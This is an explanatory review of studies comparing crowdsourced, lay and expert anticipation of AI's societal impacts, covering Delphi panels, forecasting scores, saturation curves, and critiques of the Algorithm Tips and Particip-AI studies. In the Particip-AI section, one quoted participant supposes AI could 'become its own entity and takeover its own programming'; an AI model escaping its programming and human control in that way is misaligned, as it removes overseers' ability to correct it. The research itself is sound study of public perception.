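# Crowdsourced and expert anticipation of AI's future: what the studies found and how they compare

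## Two ways of asking about AI's future, and how the answers are compared

The study of how people anticipate artificial intelligence (AI) is a small field between computer science, psychology and technology policy. Its researchers ask people to predict how AI systems will affect society, and compare the answers with one another or with what happened. Participants include AI scientists and other specialists, skilled forecasters, ordinary citizens, and crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The field calls any effect of an AI system on people or society, good or bad, an *impact*.

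Early lists of AI's impacts have a practical use. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) point out in *Anticipating Impacts* that the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, repeatedly refers to "reasonably foreseeable risks". A duty to deal with such risks presupposes that someone can foresee them, and it leaves open who should.

### Naming and forecasting

*Anticipation* means describing what a technology could do to people and society, with or without saying how likely it is. A *forecast* is a probability, number or date for a defined outcome, which somebody can score later. For example, "Chatbots could make lonely people lonelier" is an anticipation, while "There is a 30% chance that a particular national survey will find more lonely adults in 2030 than in 2025" is a forecast. Making a worry precise enough for *resolution*, the settling of a question by establishing what happened,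 often means leaving out part of the worry. The forecast here does not mention chatbots, and a rise in loneliness would not show that chatbots caused it.

Kieslich and colleagues use an older division of scenarios into predictive (what will happen?), explorative (what can happen?) and normative (how can we reach a given target?). They consider explorative scenarios the best suited to assessing AI's impacts, and require only that they be plausible. A story about a newsroom ruined by fake images has not failed if this never happens, since an editor may have read it and changed the rules. If a forecaster had given the same event a 95% chance, its absence would count against the forecast.

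When people are asked to name AI's possible impacts, their answers are therefore judged mainly by breadth, while forecasts are judged by accuracy. Studies rarely test both. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) note that forecasters usually deal with repeated events, so others can check their judgement afterwards, whereas it is usually very hard to compare a foresight exercise with what happened. They had a rare chance to do so with an exercise on the medical device industry. Nobody has made that comparison for most lists of AI's possible impacts, so the evidence shows how wide a range of impacts people anticipate, but seldom whether they were right.

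### How researchers collect the answers

*Crowdsourcing* means giving a small task to many people online, usually for pay, and combining their answers. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) used answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks. Each worker read about a government algorithm, rated on a five-point scale whether it could harm society, and explained the rating. The study drew the impacts from these explanations, so it was a naming task even though workers also gave ratings.

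*Scenario writing* is slower and yields more per person. Kieslich and colleagues asked for a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, with a place, characters who want something, and a plot that leads to some harm. Researchers then code the impacts in the stories. This method is also used to name impacts, as are most *workshops*, where a small group discusses a subject for some hours. Workshop participants can build on each other's ideas, but they can also silence each other. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists the hazards of discussion: the person who talks most sways the group, much of the talk is irrelevant, and people give in to the majority.

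RAND developed the *Delphi method* to avoid those hazards. Panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The average or median of the last round is the group's judgement. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical form, in which members use the first round to say which issues matter. The organisers merge these issues into one questionnaire, and members give numbers in the later rounds. Members whose numbers fall outside the middle half of the panel may have to give reasons. Delphi can thus serve both tasks, first naming issues and then forecasting. But most organisers skip the open first round to save labour, and a panel that starts from a ready-made list can add little to it.

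*Surveys* put the same questions to a large sample, so they are well suited to comparing groups. Open questions can collect impacts from respondents, while closed ones ask about impacts the researchers have already named. Many surveys ask how likely some effect is, but answers about a statement like "AI will damage democracy" can't be scored as forecasts because the statement has no resolution rule. Survey answers are also open to *framing effects*, which are changes caused by a question's wording rather than its substance.

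In a *forecasting tournament*, by contrast, participants give probabilities for many questions, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome, and the organisers score the forecasts as outcomes become known. People with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics, are called *superforecasters*. Tournaments are used only for forecasting, and the question writers decide which futures are worth asking about.

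### Measuring breadth

A list of impacts is usually judged by its coverage of a *harm taxonomy*, a list of kinds of harm drawn up by researchers. Two people judge, for each item in the taxonomy, whether the participants named it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to harms that people describe on the discussion site Reddit. It compared them with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from earlier expert lists, and found 13 fully covered, 8 partly covered and 3 not covered at all. But the Reddit posts also included harms that the catalogue lacks, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Coverage doesn't count these, so a lay group can at best match the experts' list. A full comparison must also check which of the lay group's harms are missing from that list.

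Coverage also ignores emphasis. A group in which 95 people name privacy and one person names each of five other harms covers six categories, the same as a group that spreads its attention evenly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, therefore used Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly answers fall across categories:

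$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all answers that fall in category $i$. If everyone names the same harm, $H$ is 0; with the 17 harm types in that study, an even spread would give about 4.09. Participants who went straight to the task scored 2.33, and those who first discussed short stories about the technology scored 3.70. The study had only 45 participants, mostly with technical backgrounds. Still, the gap is large enough that if lay people write stories and experts fill in a form, a difference in the breadth of their answers may be due entirely to the procedure.

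*Saturation* is the point at which further participants add few or no new impacts. Barnett and Diakopoulos, for instance, found an average of 3 topics per algorithm from one worker and 8.7 from five, with each extra worker adding less than the one before. The arithmetic behind such curves is simple. If a share $p$ of the population would think of some impact, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent participants names it is

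$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one person in ten would think of an impact, the chance that at least one participant names it is 41% with five participants and 88% with twenty. If nobody in that population would think of it, the chance is zero however many take part. A flat curve therefore means that more participants of the same kind, asked in the same way, would add few new impacts, but the list may still be incomplete.

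None of these measures shows whether the items are any good. Barnett and Diakopoulos concede that the workers might have produced more topics only because there were more of them, which they call "cognitive volume".

### Measuring agreement and accuracy

When two groups give numbers for the same outcomes, researchers often report the *correlation* between them, which runs from −1 to 1. It reaches 1 when one group's numbers rise in a straight line with the other's. Correlation reflects the order and relative spacing of the numbers, so it can be high even when the two groups' numbers are far apart. In the invented example below, the public and a group of experts each give the chance that each of five outcomes will happen by some date.

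| Invented outcome | Public | Experts | Happened? | Squared error, public | Squared error, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% | 40% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| C | 60% | 30% | No | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| D | 50% | 20% | No | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| E | 40% | 10% | No | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Average | 60% | 30% | | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Both groups put A first and E last, and the correlation between their estimates is exactly 1, but the estimates differ by 30 percentage points for every outcome. A minister deciding which outcome to prepare for first would get the same advice from both groups. If the minister were deciding whether to spend any money on E, however, one group would put its probability at 40% and the other at 10%. A comparison therefore needs both the correlation and the difference in level. Two groups can also have the same average estimate but rank the outcomes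 in opposite orders.

Neither figure shows who is right. For that, forecasters use the *Brier score*, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives in its common form:

$$B = \frac{(f_1-o_1)^2 + (f_2-o_2)^2 + \dots + (f_N-o_N)^2}{N}$$

Here $B$ is the score, $f_1$ is the probability given to the first event, $o_1$ is 1 if that event happened and 0 if it did not, and so on through all $N$ events. Suppose that only A happens. The public gave A an 80% chance, so its squared error on A is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$. Its squared error on B is $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$, and its average over the five events is 0.26. The experts score 0.11. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so the public did slightly worse than that in this example.

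Now suppose that A, B and C had all happened. With the same forecasts, the public would score 0.14 and the experts 0.23. A lead on only five questions can be luck, especially if all five depend on how fast AI improves, because they are then closer to one question than to five.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the United States Weather Bureau because existing schemes tempted forecasters to game them. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is $p$ but announces $f$, the expected squared error is $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. This is smallest when $f$ equals $p$, so forecasters do best by announcing what they believe. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and readers must halve scores on that scale before comparing them with scores that count only one of the errors.

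### Whom to ask

A *lay participant* is someone who takes part without professional knowledge of AI, and "the public" means a sample of such people. The main argument for asking them is *cognitive diversity*, the differences in knowledge and outlook that lead people to notice different things. A delivery driver, for example, knows what it is like to have an algorithm set their pay, which the algorithm's designers may never have considered. Kieslich and colleagues stress that researchers who work only from experts or the scientific literature narrow their view from the start.

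Another argument starts from the weaknesses of experts. Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni (2020), in *Expert biases in technology foresight*, reviewed research on errors of judgement and asked where these would arise in exercises about future technology. The biases they discuss include overconfidence, anchoring (staying close to the first number one sees), desirability bias (expecting what one hopes for), the false consensus effect (assuming that others think alike) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long things take). Barnett and Diakopoulos cite this work for a remedy, mixing experts with people from other fields and lay people.

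That argument supports mixed panels more than lay ones, because these are human biases and nothing in the list suggests that lay people are free of them. A crowd also does not represent all of humanity. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) observe in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* that crowd workers are likely to name what matters in their own country and culture.

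The argument for asking experts is that they can see problems lay people miss. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States. They found that people were widely aware of failures that appear in an AI system's output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures earlier in the process, such as in how developers gathered their data. Someone who has read a short description of a tool is unlikely to object that its inner workings are opaque. Experts also know which trends are under way and which proposals have already failed, which should help them estimate dates and probabilities.

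It is less clear how much expertise helps. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 experiment in which panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions within their own fields and less accurate on questions outside them. They read the wider research as showing that expertise helps more in judging the present than in predicting change. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* also describes expert performance as surprisingly limited outside a narrow domain. This matters for AI because a question such as "how many jobs will go?" involves both computer science and labour economics, and few people are expert in both.

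The word "expert" means little unless a study states how it selected its experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 participants, required at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions. That rule is a reasonable test of knowledge about AI's risks, but it doesn't test skill with probabilities. Superforecasters have demonstrated that skill but may know little about AI.

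### Why averages work, and when they fail

Whoever takes part, researchers usually combine the answers, and for numbers they usually take a mean or a median. Dalkey showed that the error of the mean can never exceed the average error of the individuals, and that the median is at least as close to the truth as half the group. He called this a "very weak statement", and added that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

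A more exact version is the diversity prediction theorem: the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their answers. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, illustrate it with a quantity whose true value is 0. One crowd answers 12, −14 and 3; another answers 0, −2 and 1. Both averages miss by a third, a squared error of 0.11, but the members' average squared error is 116.33 in the first crowd and 1.67 in the second. Averaging reduced error far more in the first crowd, because its members made large errors in opposite directions. Experts may resemble the second crowd. If they rely on the same information, their answers vary little, and pooling them gains little.

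Averaging more guesses does not remove an error that the guessers share. Suppose people guess the year in which a machine will pass some test. Each has a private error of typically 15 years in either direction, and all of them also guess 10 years too late because they have read the same articles. The expected squared error for the average of $k$ people is then $10^2 + 15^2/k$. One person typically misses by 18 years, the average of nine people by 11, and the average of nine hundred by 10, which is almost entirely the shared error. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) similarly notes that when judges share information, the resulting bias does not shrink as the crowd grows.

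Partly shared errors set a limit too. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that $k$ judges whose biases correlate at $\rho$ remove bias only as well as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. For twelve judges trained so alike that $\rho$ is 0.9, the result is 1.1. Their random errors do shrink, to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel's verdict looks steady while it stays about as biased as a single member. The same caution applies to Delphi panels. Once members have seen the median their answers are no longer independent, and Rowe and Wright warn that a panel of uninformed people may simply converge on the average of its own guesses.

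Cancelling errors may not fully explain why crowds do well. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports no meaningful link between how lopsided a crowd's answers are and how far off its average is, and rejects cancellation as the general explanation. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) sets a modest standard, counting a crowd as wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than that of a member drawn at random. A simple average can meet this standard and still do worse than a member picked for skill. Showing that a public average beats one typical expert therefore establishes little, and the fair comparison is with the experts' own average.

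Researchers merge lists of impacts instead of averaging them. The merged list keeps foolish items until someone removes them, but it also keeps a good idea that only one participant in a hundred had, which would have had little effect on an average.

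## Crowd workers judge 745 government algorithms

In an early test of crowdsourced anticipation, Barnett and Diakopoulos studied what crowd workers had written about algorithms used across US government bodies. They took the responses from Algorithm Tips, a tool that finds story ideas for journalists, instead of recruiting workers for the study. The way the tool works explains several of the results.

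*Towards Understanding and Supporting Journalistic Practices Using Semi-Automated News Discovery Tools* (Diakopoulos, Trielli and Lee, 2021) describes the process. Software searches government websites once a week for 67 terms such as "predictive analytics" and "risk assessment", and a second program ranks the results by relevance. During the tool's trial, a journalism student read 40 of these documents a week, discarded those that did not describe an algorithm for making decisions, and summarised each of the others in one or two sentences without jargon. The definition of an algorithm was wide enough to include a scorecard that an official fills in by hand.

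Five Mechanical Turk workers, all in the United States and paid 50 cents per rating, then saw the title, the summary and the name of the government source. They could also open the original document. They rated the statement "The algorithm described has the potential to create negative impacts in society" from 1 (completely agree) to 5 (completely disagree), so a high score means the worker saw little danger. They also had to give a reason. Three more statements covered controversy, surprise and the number of people affected, but Barnett and Diakopoulos set those answers aside because they did not yield coherent topics.

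Barnett and Diakopoulos counted a worker's reason as valid only if it was intelligible, explained the rating, and did not stop at "it depends". They labelled 2,500 reasons by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier kept 67% of all the reasons collected. In a test, human judges had accepted 82% of the reasons it let through, so nearly one in five in the final set may still be invalid. The filtering left 2,560 explanations about harm to society, covering 745 algorithms. Only 20% of the algorithms, about 149, kept all five of their explanations.

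The researchers looked for themes in these texts using a topic model, a program that groups texts by similar wording and meaning without a predefined list of themes. They tried every number of topics from 1 to 100 and settled on 53. They then read the explanations typical of each topic and merged the topics by hand into 21, dropping one that consisted of phrases like "I think that". They counted an explanation as containing a topic if the model assigned more than 5% of it to that topic. With this low threshold, the average explanation contained three of the 21 topics.

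### What the workers wrote about

| Kind of topic | Share of the 2,560 explanations |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict | neutral 46.1%, positive 44.2%, negative 5.6% |
| Area of society | environment 42.8%, healthcare other than COVID 14.4%, COVID 8.2%, infrastructure 7.1%, fraud prevention 5.3%, public safety 5.2%, education 1.4%, mental health 1.1%, children 0.9% |
| Type of impact | efficiency 25.6%, financial costs 21.9%, decision making 8.7%, sustainability 8.1%, risk assessment 7.8%, large scope 5.5% |
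| Concern about the algorithm | privacy 24.8%, bias 9.5%, harmful results 9.5% |

These shares depend heavily on which documents the tool found, and Barnett and Diakopoulos warn against treating them as representative of government algorithms in general. Some of the topics also barely count as anticipations. One worker wrote that "nothing but good can come out of knowing the level of air pollution". That explanation counts towards "environment", but the algorithm was already about the environment. I would guess that a lot of the 43% simply repeats the summary, though the exact amount is unclear.

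The ratings were mostly favourable, with a mean of 3.5 and a median of 4. In 61% of them, the worker chose a 4 or a 5, disagreeing that the algorithm could do harm. The choice of documents probably contributed to this. A journalist who tried the tool said that many entries concerned things like water quality, whereas the controversial algorithms are those that evaluate individuals. More workers also named a harm than the small "negative" share suggests, because explanations that listed harms but concluded that the benefits were greater usually counted as "positive".

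Average scores were lowest for children (2.58), bias and harmful results (2.59 each) and financial costs (2.63), and highest for the environment (4.14). Children were also the rarest topic, with about 23 explanations. One worker who mentioned children feared that false alarms could lead officials to remove them from families where they were in no danger.

A few answers show what the researchers hoped to get from a crowd. The designers of an algorithm that selects factories for inspection had presumably thought about risk and public safety. Workers pointed out that if it led to factories being shut unnecessarily, people could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer. Another worker worried that a map of fire risk would distract firefighters from unmarked areas. The researchers picked these examples and do not report how many explanations were as good.

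The eight journalists who used Algorithm Tips for eight weeks were less impressed. Most told Diakopoulos and colleagues that the workers' written reasons were not very useful, and one said the workers "weren't actually, like, really thinking deeply about this stuff". But the journalists were looking for news stories, not a full list of impacts, and they seem to have seen all the reasons, including the kind that Barnett and Diakopoulos later filtered out.

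### Testing the saturation curve

Barnett and Diakopoulos then measured how many new topics each additional worker added. For each algorithm, they put the explanations in random order, counted the distinct topics after each one, and averaged the counts over ten such orderings. The last row of the table below is a separate calculation from their published shares and does not appear in their paper.

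| Number of workers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics found | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Topics expected if workers named them independently | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 9.2 |

In their discussion, Barnett and Diakopoulos write that five workers uncover four times as many areas of impact as one, but their figures show about three times as many (8.7 versus 3). Without the three overall verdicts, which are not impacts, the ratio is similar, with one worker finding about 2 topics and five finding about 6.5.

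They take the rising curve as a sign of cognitive diversity. To see whether it is one, imagine workers who never read the summary. Each of them mentions privacy with a probability of 24.8%, children with a probability of 0.9%, and so on down the list, whatever the algorithm does. The expected number of distinct topics from five such workers is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{21}\left[1-(1-p_i)^5\right] \approx 9.2,$$

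where $p_i$ is the published share of topic $i$. Privacy contributes 0.76 to this sum and children 0.04. Workers who knew nothing about the algorithm would therefore produce a curve at least as steep as the real one, so the curve alone does not show insight into particular systems.

The real workers' slightly lower total might be a sign that they were responding to the summaries. If a summary is about air pollution, most people who read it will mention the environment, so their lists will overlap more than random lists would. But the gap is only half a topic, and it has other possible causes. One is that the figure for five workers can come only from the about 149 algorithms with five valid explanations, while the shares come from all 745. A better test would compare how often two workers agreed when they judged the same algorithm and when they judged different ones. More agreement on the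 same algorithm would show that the workers were responding to what they had read.

The flattening of the curve is also hard to interpret. Barnett and Diakopoulos suggest that five workers may be enough. In a small check on algorithms with more than five ratings, the number of topics seemed to level off at five workers for every kind of topic except types of impact. Independent workers would keep adding topics beyond that point, and by the same calculation ten of them would reach 12.7. If the levelling held up in a larger sample, it would be better evidence that workers were reacting to the same text than the rise in topics is.

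However, no such curve can pass 21, because the researchers had fixed the list of topics beforehand. A topic model also needs many similar texts to form a topic, so an idea that only two or three workers had would probably be merged into a broader one. Such rare ideas can matter. In a later study, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked 40 lay participants for ways to prevent harm from generative AI in the news. A proposal to require technology companies to get users' consent to train personalisation algorithms came up only once, but a separate group of lay participants gave it one of the highest priorities for its type of harm.

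A varied list of topics may not reflect much thought. Five workers produced eight topics for an algorithm that estimates the economic effects of climate change: environment, positive, financial costs, bias, neutral, efficiency, privacy and decision making. Barnett and Diakopoulos present this as an example of cognitive diversity. But "positive" and "neutral" are verdicts, and it is not obvious how such an estimate would affect anyone's privacy. The worker who raised privacy may have had a good reason, but the topic label does not record it. The extra topics may be only the "cognitive volume" that the researchers warn of.

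### Three concerns that the workers missed

Barnett and Diakopoulos also compared the topics with a harm taxonomy from a 2016 review, in which Mittelstadt and colleagues sorted the ethical concerns about algorithms into six groups.

| Concern | Meaning | Did the workers name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misguided evidence | The algorithm relies on biased or poor data | Yes, as "bias" |
| Inconclusive evidence | The output is uncertain, but people may act on it as if it were not | Loosely, as "harmful results" |
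| Unfair outcomes | The results treat some people or groups unfairly | Loosely, as "harmful results" |
| Inscrutable evidence | People cannot understand how the algorithm reached its output | No |
| Transformative effects | Algorithms change how people organise and understand the world | No |
| Traceability | It is hard to establish who is responsible for a harm | No |

Barnett and Diakopoulos think that inscrutable evidence lies outside the frame of reference of non-experts who see only a brief description. Li and colleagues found a similar blind spot when they surveyed a larger sample of Americans. But the task also limited what workers could notice, because the summaries described what an algorithm did and who used it, with little room for how it worked. One of the journalists, all of whom had a professional interest in government algorithms, asked for more technical information about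 the systems. An expert might have known to ask about this, but could not have found the answer in a two-sentence summary. Some of the algorithms were also simple, such as a spreadsheet that calculates a freight company's fuel consumption, and a worker who did not call that inscrutable was probably right.

The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* describes transformative effects as "subtle shifts in how the world is conceptualised and organised". Workers who judge one algorithm at a time are unlikely to think of these shifts, because a single county's flood-risk score will not reorganise society, although thousands of such scores together might. Barnett and Diakopoulos expect that asking a different question, or asking people with more technical expertise, could produce answers that mention such effects. Later studies have asked lay people directly about far more capable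 AI.

The starting material may affect the risks people name. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams. Some teams started from a list of risks that AI practitioners had written, and the others from a list that language models had written while playing the parts of people with a stake in the system. The teams with the model-written list named more risks, especially systemic ones. The result is tentative because there were so few teams. The participants were also prompted, so they may have named more risks than they would have noticed unaided.

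The workers' silence on traceability is the easiest to explain, because nobody asked them who should answer for a harm. Barnett and colleagues asked lay participants who could prevent the harms in a short story and what those actors should do. Participants gave 228 distinct pairs of actor and action, with 12 kinds of actor. Governments made up 27% of the pairs, technology companies 26% and news publishers 21%, and participants also named schools, unions and public health officials. Lay people can evidently assign responsibility, but the form had a box for the actor, so the study does not show that they would notice unprompted when responsibility for an algorithm is unclear.

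Two features of the original design further limit the comparison. First, the algorithms were already in use, so the study did not test whether a crowd can help designers while a system is still easy to change. This also meant that Barnett and Diakopoulos could have checked whether the harms workers named had occurred, but they did not. Second, they did not ask experts to do the same task. The taxonomy came from scholars reviewing a whole literature, so it does not show that experts given a two-sentence summary and 50 cents would have named all six concerns.

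Experts' ratings would not have provided an undisputed standard either. In the evaluation of *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps developers anticipate the harms of their AI applications, seven raters who worked on responsible AI disagreed about which harms were severe or likely. Comparing the harms that each group names would at least partly avoid this problem.

### Later uses of the approach

In a follow-up, *From Crowd Ratings to Predictive Models of Newsworthiness to Support Science Journalism*, Nishal and Diakopoulos (2022) compared crowd judgements with expert ones, though of newsworthiness rather than impacts. They trained a model on crowd ratings and checked its rankings against expert evaluations. Eight of the model's top ten items, and about ten of its top fifteen, met the experts' standard. Crowd ratings can therefore help predict expert judgements, even if the written reasons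 are thin.

To study impacts, the same research group has largely switched from short explanations to stories, which require more effort from each participant. According to *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of such methods, building scenarios is particularly good at helping lay people form informed judgements about complex topics.

Other researchers have used language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos trained models on descriptions of AI's negative impacts from 266 online news outlets in 30 countries, a much wider range of places than an American crowd covers. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) found that AI assistance improved teams' assessments of a chatbot companion but helped little with a system that allocates kidneys for transplant. Many of the government algorithms are more like the kidney system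 than the chatbot, because judging them takes specialist knowledge of subjects such as Medicare payments.

Language models also make the original study harder to repeat. Its workers wrote their explanations between June 2019 and January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30% of crowd workers on a summarising task used a language model when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. If 30% of workers use a model, the chance that at least two of five do is 47%, and two answers from the same model are not independent.

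*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) points out that whether model-written answers matter depends on the study's purpose. They may not matter to a designer who only wants a longer list of possible harms, but a researcher who wants to know which harms lay people notice would have to detect and discard them.

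## Lay people imagine future uses of AI, their harms and their benefits

Crowd workers in the Barnett and Diakopoulos study judged algorithms that governments already used, while *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) let 295 people in the United States come up with uses of AI themselves. The researchers described two imaginary systems. "Tech-X" resembles the chatbots and image generators of the time. It follows instructions, holds conversations, writes stories and code, makes pictures and answers questions about almost anything. "Tech-X 10" comes five to ten years later and has knowledge that matches or exceeds an expert's. It solves problems creatively, connects to the internet and other devices, and reads huge amounts of data within seconds.

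For each system, participants said whether it should exist, how sure they were, and which tasks it could help with or automate. They then picked the one task they thought AI would change most drastically, and answered all the remaining questions about that task. One participant chose "How countries protect themselves against aggression and the threat of nuclear war", and gave these answers:

| What participants had to describe | This participant's answer |
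|---|---|
| Benefit of developing the use | Countries would have time "to alleviate the threat and use diplomacy" |
| Harm if someone misuses it | "possibly the total destruction of earth" |
| Harm if it works badly | Something or someone "would be destroyed without notice" |
| Harm of not developing it | Not being "fully prepared in case disaster was headed our way" |
| Benefit of not developing it | No risk that AI would "become its own entity and takeover its own programming" |

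After each answer, participants named the people it would affect most and rated the size of the effect on an eight-point scale. To make the ratings comparable, the researchers tied the scale to examples of benefits, from a free meal to stopping a war, and of harms, from jaywalking to terrorism. At the end, participants said whether the use should be developed, how confident they were and how likely others were to agree. The paper does not report this participant's verdict, but it lists the case among those rated high for both benefit and harm.

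This participant mentioned an AI takeover only in the last row, after two earlier chances to name a harm. The participant probably would not have mentioned it if the questionnaire had left out the questions about not developing the use.

Mun and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They sought 30 people for each combination of five ethnic groups and two age bands. The sample was varied but not representative. About 59% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 162 participants called themselves liberal, compared with 51 who chose conservative.

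Three of the researchers read 80 participants' answers and agreed on a set of codes, such as "misinformation" or "overreliance". The language model GPT-4 then applied the codes to everyone else's answers. One answer could receive several codes, so the percentages below overlap. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well GPT-4's coding matched their own. It ranged from 0.51 for the benefits of developing a use to 0.87 for the groups harmed by failures, so small differences between the codes' percentages mean little.

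### Better tools or a different society

Participants listed about 3.5 tasks for each system.

| Kind of use | Tech-X (1,032 tasks) | Tech-X 10 (992 tasks) | Task chosen as most changed (295) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal life | 45.7% | 39.2% | 29.5% |
| Artistic expression | 13.4% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Writing help | 11.5% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Data analysis | 8.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Medicine | 4.9% | 10.5% | 13.9% |
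| Research | 3.0% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Replacing human workers | 0.8% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| Solving societal problems | 0.3% | 8.7% | 9.5% |

The increase in the last row, from about 3 tasks to 86, is the most striking. Participants wanted Tech-X 10 to find answers to poverty, mediate between countries at war and make education affordable. But more than nine in ten of its tasks had no such societal aim, and 22% were everyday chores, only slightly below the 25% for Tech-X. Most people seem to have imagined a better assistant in much the same world. Even the societal tasks were problems for AI to solve, and few answers described a society that AI had reorganised, although those about replacing workers came close.

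It is also unclear how much of the change came from the system's greater ability. The wording of the descriptions may have prompted some answers. The description of Tech-X mentioned stories, illustrations and paintings, and artistic uses were common, while the description of Tech-X 10 mentioned massive amounts of data, and data analysis doubled. Everyone also answered about Tech-X first, and translation fell from 8.0% to 1.3% of tasks, presumably because people had already listed it. Showing each system to a separate random group would remove the effect of question order, but not the effect of the wording.

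Asking people to ignore technical limits may not change their answers much. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries. A version of Claude asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and another program sorted each person's answer under one main wish. Only 9.4% wished above all for AI to solve society's problems, close to the 9.5% of chosen tasks in *Particip-AI*, though the match may be a coincidence because the questions and samples differ. The interviews also show that a one-off text box can miss what people hope for, since many users first talked about productivity and mentioned time with their families only when the interviewer asked what they hoped to gain from being more productive.

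Mun and colleagues contrast their participants' interest in personal life and society with the AI industry's focus on business. Only 5.2% of the tasks participants suggested for Tech-X concerned work. However, the researchers based their description of the industry on a published report, not a count of companies' products. Their question also asked for tasks that "you might have" the system do, which invites personal examples. Some tasks outside the work category, such as adapting a CV to a job advertisement, are closely related to work. Among Anthropic's users, the most common wish (18.8%) was to do their jobs better.

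### Comparing the harms with expert lists

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also used, groups 1,725 risks from 74 expert frameworks into seven domains. The table below matches those domains with the closest codes from *Particip-AI*. The matching is rough and does not come from either paper.

| Expert domain | Closest lay codes | Named as misuse | Named as failure |
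|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Bias | not among the common codes | not among the common codes |
| Privacy and security | Data security and privacy | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Misinformation | Misinformation | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Manipulation of people | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Personal financial loss | 16.3% | 20.7% |
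| | Environmental harm | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | Incorrect output | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| | Extinction | 5.8% | 2.0% |

Participants described harms in nearly every domain, which is good coverage given that each considered only one use. Asking about misuse and failure separately probably helped. Participants rarely mentioned manipulation as a result of failure, while physical harm was more common under failure (23.7%) than under misuse (12.9%).

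Mun and colleagues compared the answers with an earlier expert list by Solaiman and colleagues. They report that lay people added harms or described them in more detail, including distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress. For example, one participant expected a medical system's failures to reduce trust in doctors. Only a minority raised these concerns, with distrust of institutions appearing in 5.8% of answers about misuse and 5.4% of those about failure, or about 16 or 17 people each time. Mun and colleagues give no full count of which expert harms participants named, so their claim that the two lists are complementary rests mainly on examples.

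Participants said less than the experts about AI's environmental harms and about the people who label its training data. Only four or five named an environmental harm of developing the use they imagined, and one of them meant that a faulty system could set back the fight against climate change. Elsewhere, a participant listed AI's electricity consumption as a reason not to develop a use.

The format may explain part of this gap, since one person's meal planner doesn't use enough electricity to stand out as a harm. Li and colleagues, who showed people 24 scenarios with a fictional chatbot called Waso, left out resource demands because these rarely show up in a single interaction. Their survey therefore doesn't show whether lay people overlook the problem or would raise it if asked a different question.

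Few participants in *Particip-AI* wrote about bias, but when Mun and colleagues asked who would suffer most from misuse, 13.2% named the poor and 10.8% named minorities or vulnerable people.

### What is lost if nobody builds it

*Particip-AI* asked people what harm could come from not developing a use of AI, which risk lists rarely cover. The most common group of answers (32.9%) concerned limits on human potential, such as wasted time and inefficiency, and 26.1% concerned lost access to information or help. One participant said immigrants would have more trouble getting translations. But 16.6% of participants saw no harm in leaving their chosen use undeveloped, while only 1.7% could think of no harm from misuse.

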